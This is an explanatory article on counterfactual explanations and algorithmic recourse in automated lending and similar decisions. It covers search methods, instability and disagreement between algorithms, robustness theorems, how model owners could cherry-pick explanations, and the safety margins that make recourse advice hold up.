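# Weaknesses of Counterfactual Explanations: Instability, Manipulation and Misleading Recourse

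## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is used for

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of a person's data, close to the original, that a machine-learning model would accept. It is usually given to someone the model has refused. Lenders, employers and public agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and the models often contain thousands or millions of numerical weights that no applicant could make sense of. A counterfactual explanation lets these organisations tell an applicant what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision, without disclosing the model's internals. In the standard example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000.

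The example is from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They wrote during a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that the law contains no binding right of this kind, but that organisations should give counterfactuals anyway, for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones. They name one close forerunner in machine learning, in which Martens and Provost looked for the words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it as adult content.

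The idea spread quickly, and *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou et al., 2026) collects 27 methods for computing such explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) lists several concerns from earlier research. A small change in a person's data can produce a different explanation, a small departure from the recommended change can make that change worthless, and a dishonest model owner can train a model whose explanations are unstable.

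### The basic terms, in a two-feature example

Take a lender whose model uses only income and savings. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The model computes

score = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings − 1

and accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. An applicant at (0, 0), average on both counts, scores −1 and gets a refusal.

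The *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the decision switches from refusal to acceptance. Here it is the line 0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings = 1. The applicant's counterfactual explanation is the accepted point nearest to her, (0.8, 0.6), where the score is 0.64 + 0.36 − 1 = 0. Its straight-line distance from her is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.

*Recourse* is the set of changes that the lender advises her to make to reverse the decision, here raising income by 0.8 and savings by 0.6. The *cost of recourse* measures the effort of those changes, usually as a distance between the original and the altered data, and here it is 1. The recourse has *validity* for a given model if that model accepts her once she has made the changes. This recourse is valid, but it is fragile because it takes her to the nearest accepted point, which lies exactly on the boundary.

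An *actionable feature* is one that the person can change, such as savings, as opposed to age or birthplace. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) adds an intermediate kind that can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. Such restrictions change the advice. If the applicant's income is fixed, the smallest change that works is to raise her savings alone, by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

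Changing the distance measure can also change the explanation, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the lender adds up the changes in the two features instead of measuring the straight-line distance. The advice to raise both income and savings now has a distance of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while raising income alone has a distance of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The nearest accepted point therefore moves to (1.25, 0), and the explanation no longer mentions savings.

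These statements describe only what the model would output for different inputs, not what would happen in the world if the applicant got a raise. In causal inference, a counterfactual is instead the outcome the same person would have had under a different treatment. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can compute counterfactuals of the first kind without knowing how the features affect one another.

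### The objective and the search

To find a counterfactual automatically, Wachter and colleagues turn the task into a minimisation. Write x for the person's data, x′ for the altered data, f for the model and y′ for the score that the person needs. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a prediction term, which shrinks as the model's output on the altered data approaches the target. The second part is the distance between the altered data and the original data. The number λ sets how much the prediction term counts relative to the distance, and the procedure raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

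For d they suggest a weighted sum of the changes in the single features:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the dataset's median. For yearly incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds, the median is 30, the differences are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the median absolute deviation is 10. A rise of £10,000 then adds 1 to the distance. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 69, nearly all of it due to the highest income, so dividing by it instead would make a £10,000 rise add little to the distance. Dividing by the median absolute deviation also puts pounds, years and exam points on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, and a short list of changes is easier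 to explain.

The search works like training a neural network, except that the algorithm adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. At each step it computes the gradient, which measures how the objective would change if each feature moved slightly, and shifts the features in the direction that lowers the objective. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard optimiser, and remarked that any optimiser able to train the model seemed to work equally well. With a complex model, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

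In the two-feature example, raising λ moves the minimum closer to the boundary. With a target score of 0 and straight-line distance, the minimum for any λ above one half lies a fraction 1 − 1/(2λ) of the way from the applicant to the boundary, which is 50% at λ = 1, 90% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 50. The minimum always stays on the refused side, so whoever runs the search has to aim slightly past the threshold or check at the end that the model accepts the point.

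The first experiments showed that a counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to exactly the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, a plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. For two others it produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Weighting the distance by median absolute deviation gave a much more sensible answer for the first student from the same network, with an exam score of 34 and an unchanged grade average.

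The search for a counterfactual can also fail. Ahmed and colleagues tested up to 50 refused cases per setting and found valid counterfactuals every time for linear models of two datasets, one on reoffending and one on credit. For neural networks, the rate fell to 74% on the reoffending data and 70% on the credit data. An older benchmark, *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), reports 100% for a neural network on the same public credit data and 50% on census income data. Rates this far apart probably reflect differences in the networks and search settings as much as the method itself, which is a reason to check every explanation against the model before giving it to anyone.

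### What other methods add

Most later methods keep this structure. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes the common problem as finding the lowest-cost actionable change that produces a favourable prediction, and notes that in practice most approaches minimise a prediction loss plus a weighted cost. The methods differ in what they add to those two terms or in how they search for the change.

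*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals at once. DiCE adds a term that favours sets whose members differ, so that a person who cannot follow one suggestion may be able to follow another.

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) introduces prototype-guided search, which pulls the counterfactual towards a typical member of the accepted class. This speeds up the search and improves data support, which means being in a region where similar real cases are found. The paper gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms in the model's input may raise the valuation above that threshold, but if the floor area stays the same, the result doesn't resemble any real house in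 the higher bracket.

Ustun and colleagues use integer programming to search a grid of permitted changes for linear models. The search either finds the easiest change that would alter the model's decision or proves that none exists.

Causal recourse, proposed by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) in *Algorithmic Recourse*, uses a model of how changing one feature alters others. In their example, an applicant would need $25,000 more salary if nothing else changed, but because people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 brings enough extra savings to win approval. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to a lay audience, and that a person who only wants to check her file for errors does not need one. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different needs, and the causal model matters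 once somebody intends to act on the advice.

Ahmed and colleagues sort counterfactual methods into six families: gradient search; constraint solvers such as integer programming; searches in a compressed representation of the data; methods that fit a simple stand-in model around the person; trial-and-error searches that need only the model's outputs; and methods that start from real accepted cases. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which language-model agents query the decision model to find several valid alternatives. Ahmed and colleagues found no method that was best overall. On the reoffending data, for example, one method built to withstand changes to the model altered all seven features of every case, while the Wachter search altered one.

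### Three uses and what each requires

People mainly use counterfactual explanations to understand a decision, advise the person it affects, and audit the model. The same explanation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Someone who wants to understand a refusal, perhaps in order to contest it, needs a true statement about the decision already made. Truth is easy to check, since anyone with access to the model can run the altered data through it, but it is a weak requirement. In the loan example, (0.8, 0.6), (1.25, 0) and (0, 1.67) are all true counterfactuals, and they suggest three different reasons for the refusal: too little income and savings, too little income, and too little savings. An explanation meant to convey why the decision was made should therefore not depend on incidental choices in the search, and should be similar for people in similar positions.

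Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would supply the grounds. If the bank names an income threshold and the applicant already earns more than that, she knows that her file is wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, however, Huang and Grote (2026) consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If the bank had mistyped her savings and the explanation mentioned only income, nothing in it would lead her to the mistake. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

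Advice about a future decision has to remain valid after the person acts on it. Günther and colleagues describe an applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn $5,000 more a year, save it, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would serve just as well and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and better paid, but the bank stated neither. In the two-feature example, more income or savings never hurts, because both weights are positive. Exceeding the advice can hurt in a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. Günther and colleagues show one in which working more hours than the explanation recommends leads back to refusal. They propose stating the limits alongside the advice. For one decision tree trained on German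 credit data, the advice to save 100 marks holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. The 32-year-old would also need the bank to keep its model, or at least to honour the advice it gave under the old one.

Auditing concerns a model's predictions for everyone it might be applied to, so a handful of explanations can mislead even if each is true. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race to white, which shows that race affected those predictions. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. They expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

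An auditor may also want to know whether some people have no way to win approval. A gradient search that finds nothing does not prove this, because it may have missed a route that exists. The integer programs of Ustun and colleagues settle the question for linear models and for the set of changes that the auditor has declared possible. Fairness audits also compare how difficult recourse is for different groups, and the result depends partly on the search method. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) therefore draws its 3,357 counterfactuals from three search methods.

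## Why the same case can receive different explanations

An explanation method is unstable when it gives different advice to nearly identical people, or to the same person asking twice. Sometimes one piece of advice is much harder to follow than the other. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) describe a lender who refuses two applicants with similar finances. One learns that a small rise in monthly income would be enough, and the other that she needs a large rise and several other changes. Artelt and colleagues regard this difference as a failure of individual fairness, the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment.

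Some variation is appropriate because different people can need different advice. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) treats the right amount of variation as dependent on the application, and aims only for explanations that are unaffected by trivial changes such as random noise in the data.

Instability differs from the problem of advice that stays the same but stops working. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2022) draws this distinction in an appendix. The paper studies advice that remains valid for everyone in a small neighbourhood around the applicant, and contrasts this with stability of cost, meaning how little the minimum cost of recourse varies across that neighbourhood.

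In the two-feature loan model, explanations can be stable and still give advice that fails. An applicant at (0, 0) is told to raise income by 0.8 and savings by 0.6, a distance of 1. Someone at (−0.05, 0) gets nearly the same advice, with a distance of 1.04, so the explanations are stable. But if the first applicant's income is really −0.05 and she follows the advice for (0, 0), her score will be −0.04 and she will be refused again.

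Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also prove two links between these properties. If anyone in the neighbourhood has no recourse, no single piece of advice can work for everybody there. If one piece of advice does work for everybody, and they can all make the same changes with the same effort, then the effort needed for any neighbour's easiest recourse differs from the applicant's by at most the effort the shared advice requires. This limit is loose. If the shared advice takes 3 units of effort, the applicant's easiest recourse could still take 0.5 and her neighbour's 3.

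### Searches that stop in different places

One cause of instability is that the search for a counterfactual can settle in a local minimum. Suppose a model has one feature, and its score is lowest at 0 and rises in both directions, reaching the acceptance threshold at 1 and at −3. The search starts from each person's own data and moves towards higher scores. For a person at 0.01, it moves right and reaches the threshold at 1, a change of 0.99. For a person at −0.01, it moves left and reaches the threshold at −3, a change of 2.99, even though the accepted point at 1 was only 1.01 away.

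An exact search could not produce such a gap if it minimized distance alone and everyone had the same options. A person can always use her neighbour's counterfactual, and her distance to it is at most the neighbour's distance plus the distance between the two of them. Near-identical people therefore have nearly equal minimum distances to a counterfactual, whatever the model. If one of two such applicants is told to make much larger changes, either the search has missed a closer counterfactual or the two face different restrictions on what they can change. A dishonest owner can even train a model so that the search gets stuck at distant counterfactuals for some groups and not others.

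Random restarts, which Wachter and colleagues used, make a bad local minimum less likely. But the result then depends on random numbers, so the same person can get different explanations on different runs. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, using a random version of DiCE. This version replaces one of the person's values with a value from the training data, then tries replacing two, then three, and stops at the first version that the model accepts.

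One experiment used a random forast model and 500 cases from census income data. It tried 50 seeds for the explanation search and 50 for training the model. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. The average number of changed features varied more with the search seed than with the model seed. Each run was then repeated with changes to sensitive features, such as sex, forbidden. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, this restriction reduced the average number of changes. An exhaustive search for the fewest changes cannot do worse when it has more features to choose from, so the unrestricted runs in those pairs must have missed shorter explanations.

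Fixing the random seed makes one person's explanation repeatable but doesn't improve it. The searches for two nearly identical people can still end in different minima.

### What counts as nearest

Even a perfect search needs a definition of distance, and in the loan example the advice changed with that definition. It also depends on how each feature is scaled. Raising income alone takes 1.25 units and raising savings alone takes 1.67, so if the lender counts a unit of savings as less than three quarters of a unit of income, the smallest summed absolute change comes from raising savings instead of income. Rescaling the data could be enough to cause this switch. Artelt and colleagues point out that with this kind of distance, people with similar data may get explanations based on entirely different features.

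Hinns and colleagues construct a case in which the choice of distance determines whether an applicant learns of discrimination. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract, and the search has found five valid counterfactuals. If the provider ranks them by the number of changed features, the best one raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. If the provider ranks them by straight-line distance on rescaled data, the best one raises her income to €26,000, gives her a permanent contract and makes her a year older. The straight-line distances of these two counterfactuals are 1.044 and 1.025, a difference of less than 2%. Both rankings are standard, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

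### How large the differences are

Artelt and colleagues measured how far a counterfactual moves when the case changes slightly. They trained three kinds of classifier on each of three public datasets and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the features. They then summed the absolute differences, across features, between the counterfactuals for the original and noisy cases. They tested both the nearest counterfactuals and ones that must also have data support. The table gives the range of medians across the three classifiers, next to the average size of the noise, about 0.8 per feature.

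| Data | Features | Average size of the noise | Nearest counterfactuals | Counterfactuals with data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

Requiring counterfactuals to have data support made them more stable in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The gain was at least 74% on the wine data but only 4 to 8% on the breast cancer data. The nearest counterfactuals moved about as far as the cases had, so their instability is less alarming than it looks from the raw numbers.

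The same caution applies to a theorem in the paper. For a linear classifier with d features and noise of this size, the expected squared distance between the two nearest counterfactuals is d − 1. Artelt and colleagues call this growth with the number of features a curse of dimensionality. However, the formula compares where two people end up, not what they have to change. In a linear model, the nearest accepted point lies straight across the decision boundary. Noise parallel to the boundary, which makes up d − 1 of the d directions, shifts the person and the counterfactual together, so the recommended changes stay the same. Only noise towards or away from the boundary alters the advice, and the expected squared difference in the recommended changes is 1 for any number of features.

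Disagreement between algorithms is much harder to explain away, because the person stays the same. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, applied ten publicly available algorithms, four of them variants of one called NICE, to 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset they trained a random forest and a neural network, and explained 200 cases. On average, the explanations for a single case together used 62% of the features for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks. This share ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets, and neither the number of features nor the quality of the model predicted it well. In one census case, nine of the ten algorithms found a counterfactual, and together they changed 13 of the 14 features.

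They also found that, on average, more than 99.6% of features were missing from at least one explanation. A provider with all ten algorithms can therefore nearly always find an explanation that avoids a given feature, such as sex or race. The figure does not by itself prove that the explanations disagree, since a single explanation that changes two of 14 features already leaves out 86% of them.

Algorithms that seek data support together covered a wider range of features than those that only minimise distance, mainly because each of their explanations changes more features. This is compatible with the finding that data support makes explanations steadier, because Artelt and colleagues compared similar cases under one method, while Brughmans and colleagues compared different methods on the same case. A lender that adopts a method with data support may give similar applicants more consistent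 advice, while another lender using the same model with a different method may give them quite different advice.

Newer studies still find that explanations disagree. Hinns and colleagues found that switching between versions of DiCE changed the results more than changing the seed within its random version. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals, and describes choosing among them as a trade-off between conflicting measures of quality.

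### A limit that better methods cannot remove

Exact search and an agreed distance would get rid of much of this variation, but some of it comes from the models. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a theorem about attributions, which are explanations that give each feature a weight. They ask for two properties:

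- **Recourse sensitivity.** Whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome by moving at most a distance δ, the weights point in a direction that leads to one.
- **Continuity.** A small enough change in the person's data causes only a small change in the weights.

They show that, under mild conditions on what people want and can change, for every limit δ there is a model for which no attribution method has both properties. The model can be continuous, and even as simple as a quadratic function.

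Suppose a model has one feature, x, and accepts anyone for whom |x| is at least 1. The nearest accepted point is 1 for a person at +0.01 and −1 for a person at −0.01. The first person is therefore advised to increase x and the second to decrease it, although they differ by only 0.02.

A more sophisticated method could send both of them right by 1.01, which would work for each. But a person at −0.6 can only go left, because reaching 1 would take a move of 1.6, which is too far. For the same reason, a person at +0.6 can only go right. The advice therefore has to switch from negative to positive somewhere between them. If it changed continuously, it would pass through zero, and someone who could have had recourse would get no direction. To avoid this, the advice has to jump, so the new method only changes which people near the jump get opposite directions.

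The conflict in this example arises only when the limit on movement is at least 1 but less than 2. With a limit of 2 or more, every refused person could go right. With a limit below 1, people in the middle would have no recourse, so the advice could pass through zero there without harm. A larger limit does not solve the problem in general, since a limit of 10 causes the same conflict in a model that accepts when |x| is at least 8.

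The theorem concerns attributions, but it also applies quite directly to counterfactuals. Fokkema and colleagues subtract the original data from the counterfactual and treat the result, one number per feature, as an attribution. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, so continuity fails. In their two-feature example, the model refuses everyone inside a circle. All directions are equally good from the centre, and people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice.

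The result is weaker than its title suggests, because it guarantees only that some models have this problem. Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is unique and changes continuously if the accepted region is convex (the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it) and nothing restricts which features people can change. The linear loan model has a convex accepted region, but most models used in practice probably do not, since decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with an added squared feature can produce non-convex ones.

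The theorem also does not establish how many people a switch affects. When people want only acceptance and face no restrictions, the points with tied nearest counterfactuals have zero total volume. Fokkema and colleagues warn that this should not reassure us, because each switch is surrounded by a neighbourhood of people with near neighbours on the other side. How many real applicants are in such neighbourhoods depends on the model and the population.

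The theorem also concerns the direction of advice and does not imply that similar people must make changes of different sizes. The people at +0.01 and −0.01 are sent in opposite directions, but each must move 0.99. This is less unfair than one applicant needing a small rise in income while a nearly identical applicant needs a large one. When continuity conflicts with recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, since consistent advice does little for an applicant if following it does not get her accepted.

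### Offering several options, and who chooses them

One response is to offer several counterfactuals instead of one. Wachter and colleagues already thought that several diverse counterfactuals might often help more than the closest one, and Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people many or all of the directions that work. In the one-feature example with a limit of 1.5, everyone between −0.5 and +0.5 would see both −1 and 1, so the people at +0.01 and −0.01 would get the same list. Just past +0.5, −1 is more than 1.5 away, so the list contains only 1. The list still changes abruptly at that point, but people on either side share an option that works.

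Another approach is to keep one recommendation and state for whom it holds. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable around the input if the model refuses a range of similar people now and would accept them all after the same change. In the one-feature example, moving right by 1.05 works for everyone from −0.05 up to 1. For the applicant in the German credit data who was advised to save 100 marks, the range covers people under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved.

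They prove that a counterfactual is informative, in a formal sense, about how the model behaves if and only if it comes with such a range or with a range of accepted points around the counterfactual itself. Because the range may be too small to be useful, they want providers to print its size.

A list of explanations must be short for people to read it, so somebody has to choose what goes on it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations that highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, found that ten algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one case in Australian credit data. How much the choice matters depends on whose interests the chooser serves. Varied explanations are useful to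 data scientists debugging their own company's model, but a bank facing an applicant who may sue has a reason to pick the explanation that causes it the least trouble, even when every explanation on its list is true.

Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose the method, the distance, the restrictions on changes, the computing budget and the seeds, and want each sector to agree on common standards for them. Disclosure after the fact would not stop a bank from running 50 seeds, keeping the one whose explanations it likes best and reporting only that seed. Anyone who reran the procedure would get the same explanations the bank had published. Having someone other than the bank set the seeds in advance would prevent this.

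## Advice that fails when the applicant's details are slightly off

A lender bases its advice on the data on file and assumes that the applicant will follow it exactly. But the income on file may be out of date, the applicant may save slightly less than the lender recommended, or her working hours may fall while she is saving.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat recourse as a contract in which the lender commits to reversing its decision once the applicant does what it asked. They argue that this promise is only worth making if the advice still works when her data contains plausible errors.

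### Advice that works for everyone nearby

They call an action *adversarially robust* if it is valid for every person in a set B(x) around the applicant's recorded data x:

h(CF(x′, a)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x)

Here h is the model's decision, with 1 for acceptance, and a is the action. CF(x′, a) is the data that a person at x′ would have after carrying out the action, including any effects on her other features. B(x) is the set of data points that might describe the applicant now or by the time she reapplies. "Adversarially" refers to the worst case and doesn't require an attacker, so an action is fragile if it fails at even one point in B(x).

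The actions in this definition change a feature *by* an amount. An error in an applicant's recorded savings carries over into the result if the lender advises her to raise them by £1,000, but not if it advises her to raise them to £5,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose the first form because advice that set every feature to a target value would be immune to errors in the starting data. Lenders can therefore remove one source of failure, without any drawback, by stating targets. Errors in features that the advice leaves alone, such as working hours, would still affect the result.

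The simplest choice for B(x) is a ball that contains every point within a distance ε of x. A ball ignores the causal links between features, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues build a causal neighbourhood instead. They give each feature a small push, with a combined length of at most ε, and let the effects spread to the other features. In their example, savings equal income plus a personal component, so a push of 0.1 to income also raises savings by 0.1. Someone with 0.1 more of both is therefore 0.1 away. Someone with income 0.1 higher and savings 0.1 lower is about 0.22 away, because savings need a push of −0.2 to offset the rise from income and end up 0.1 lower. In a ball, both people would be 0.14 away. The causal neighbourhood therefore extends further towards combinations of features that tend to occur together.

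### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that, if three conditions hold, the recourse that takes the least effort is never robust, however small the neighbourhood. The proof is by contradiction. Take the applicant at (0, 0) who cannot change her income. Her least-effort option is to raise her savings by 1.67. Suppose this advice also worked for a neighbour with 0.01 less in savings. The model would then accept the neighbour with savings of 1.66. But the applicant could reach the same point by raising her own savings by only 1.66, so raising them by 1.67 would not be her least-effort option.

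The first condition is that the cost is strictly convex in the size of the changes and lowest when nothing changes. The second is that if a set of changes is possible, the same changes scaled down are possible too. The third is that each feature equals some function of its causes plus an independent term.

The first condition excludes the most common cost measures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state that weighted norms, which include straight-line distance and the sum of absolute changes, satisfy it. But a norm exactly doubles when every change doubles, whereas a strictly convex cost that starts at zero more than doubles. Their proof also shrinks only one feature and relies on the cost being subadditive, meaning that making two changes together costs no more than making them separately. Neither strict convexity nor subadditivity guarantees that shrinking a single feature lowers the cost.

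The theorem can be saved by shrinking all the recommended changes by the same tiny percentage. The second condition allows this, and the smaller changes have a lower cost under any norm. If the causal effects are continuous, some neighbour following the original advice would arrive at exactly the same point as the applicant following the smaller version, so the contradiction still holds.

The second condition is a more serious restriction, because many features change in whole steps. If savings could rise only in steps of 0.5, the advice requiring the smallest change would be to raise them by 2, since 1.5 is not enough. The score would then be 0.2, and the advice would still work despite any error of length up to 0.2. The paper's experiments leave out this kind of margin. For example, they treat education, recorded in 16 levels, as continuous.

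Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained linear models and neural networks on five datasets: two on reoffending, one on census income, one on German credit and a partly synthetic one on loans. For people the models had refused, they computed recourse that required only small changes, then searched for the smallest shift in a person's starting data that would make the advice fail. Shifts of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² standard deviations were enough. The standard deviation of age in the census data is 13.6 years, so equivalent shifts in age would be between about seven minutes and about 50 days.

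Advice for linear models was the most fragile, because the search finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. With neural networks, the search often stops a little past the decision boundary, which accidentally gives the applicant some protection. These figures are for shifts in the most harmful direction, and a shift in the opposite direction would usually do no damage. The results for one of the reoffending datasets are also little guide to usable advice, because the only feature that could change was the number of past offences, and the experiment allowed it to fall, which a real person's cannot.

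### Adding a safety margin

For a linear model, robust advice is easy to compute. If the weights have length ‖w‖ and the features do not affect one another, an action is robust exactly when it raises the applicant's score to at least ε‖w‖ instead of zero. The lender can raise the threshold by that amount and run its usual search.

In the loan example, the weight vector (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, so an uncertainty of 0.1 requires a score of 0.1. The applicant's target moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.88, 0.66), and the distance she must move rises from 1 to 1.1. Causal links between features can raise the required score further. If savings rise one for one with income, a one-unit change in income changes the score by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and the required score becomes 0.1 × √(1.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.15.

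The margin makes up a larger share of the effort for people who were nearly accepted. An applicant with a score of −0.1 would have to move a distance of 0.1 without the margin and twice that with it. The margin also adds more effort when people are restricted in what they can change. If the applicant at (0, 0) cannot change her income, the increase in her savings has to cover possible errors in both features, so the margin raises the required increase from 1.67 to 1.83.

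If she could add at most 1.75, she would have ordinary recourse but no robust recourse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model accepts people in stripes narrower than the uncertainty. Everyone can reach a stripe, but the uncertainty is always large enough to put them outside it. They also prove that everyone has robust recourse if all features are actionable, the causal effects are linear, and the model accepts at least one possible person along with her whole neighbourhood. For a linear model with linear causal effects, one actionable feature without an upper limit is generally enough.

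For neural networks, finding advice that still works when the applicant's details are slightly off takes two nested searches. The inner search looks for the similar applicant for whom the current advice works worst, and the outer search adjusts the advice until it works for that applicant too. The inner search can miss the worst case, so this procedure doesn't guarantee that the advice will work for every similar applicant.

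Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested both methods with uncertainties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. For linear models, every shift that broke the advice was slightly larger than the uncertainty it was meant to withstand, so applicants did not have to make unnecessary changes for protection. For neural networks, the method worked well at 0.001 and 0.01, but some of the advice failed at 0.1 and 0.5. Even the successes are weaker evidence than for linear models, because the attack used to test the advice may have missed some failures.

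### Who pays for the margin

A higher threshold puts the whole burden of uncertainty on the applicant. The lender could instead keep the easier advice and approve any applicant who followed it, even if her final score fell slightly short. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reject this solution. In their example, an applicant reaches her savings target but has lost some working hours, and the model still predicts that she will default. Granting the loan could cost the bank money and leave her bankrupt.

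That is a good reason not to ignore a large change in someone's circumstances. It is a much weaker reason not to ignore the tiny shifts in their own experiments, since a person whose age is wrong by 50 days is hardly a worse risk. In the linear example, the lender can allow for the same error either by asking the applicant to cover an extra distance of 0.1 or by accepting people who followed its advice with scores down to −0.1. A lender could reasonably absorb small errors itself and ask for a margin only against larger ones.

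Another way to share the burden is to train a different model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add two penalties to training, one for curving sharply near real cases and one for relying on features that people cannot change. With an uncertainty of 0.1, this raised the percentage of people for whom the search found robust recourse by up to 100%, and the recourse usually required similar or smaller changes than under ordinary training. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and did not fall on the other three. Training on actionable features alone also made robust recourse more common, but those models often predicted poorly.

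They describe the loss of accuracy as a burden shifted to the decision-maker. Applicants would probably bear some of it too, because a less accurate lending model may refuse more people who would have repaid.

### Advice carried out imprecisely

A lender may advise an applicant to earn $500 more, and the applicant may then get a raise of $505 or $499.95. This example comes from *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022), which studies advice that people carry out inexactly. If the features do not affect one another, an error in execution has the same effect as an equal error in the starting data, since both move the end point by the same amount. The paper differs from work that guards against the worst case mainly in how it measures risk. It calculates the *invalidation rate*, the probability that the advice fails when random errors affect the result.

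Suppose each feature ends up off target by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. In a linear model, these errors add up to a normally distributed error in the score, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. If the advice aims for a score of s, it fails when the error is below −s, which happens with probability

invalidation rate = 1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Advice that ends exactly on the boundary has s = 0, so it fails half the time, however small the errors are. To bring the rate down to r, the advice has to aim for a score of σ‖w‖ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r).

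In the loan example with σ = 0.1, a 5% failure rate requires a score of 0.1 × 1.645, or about 0.164, which raises the cost from 1 to about 1.16. A 1% rate raises it to about 1.23. Each further percentage point of reduction adds more to the cost than the last, but in this example even good protection adds fairly little.

The advice from the previous method, with a score of 0.1 and a cost of 1.1, would fail about 16% of the time under this noise. Its guarantee still holds, because it covers only errors up to 0.1 in length. When two features each have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 61% of the combined errors are longer than 0.1, although most of those do not push the applicant back across the boundary. An uncertainty of 0.1 is the maximum length of the combined error in the previous method, but the standard deviation of each feature's error in this one.

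Pawelczyk and colleagues built a search called PROBE that lets the applicant choose the acceptable failure rate. It adds a penalty to the usual objective whenever the estimated rate exceeds the one she chose. For a neural network, PROBE applies the formula to a straight-line approximation of the model around the proposed point. For other kinds of noise, it estimates the rate by sampling. For a random forest, it trains a single decision tree to approximate the forest, then adds up the probabilities of landing in each accepted region.

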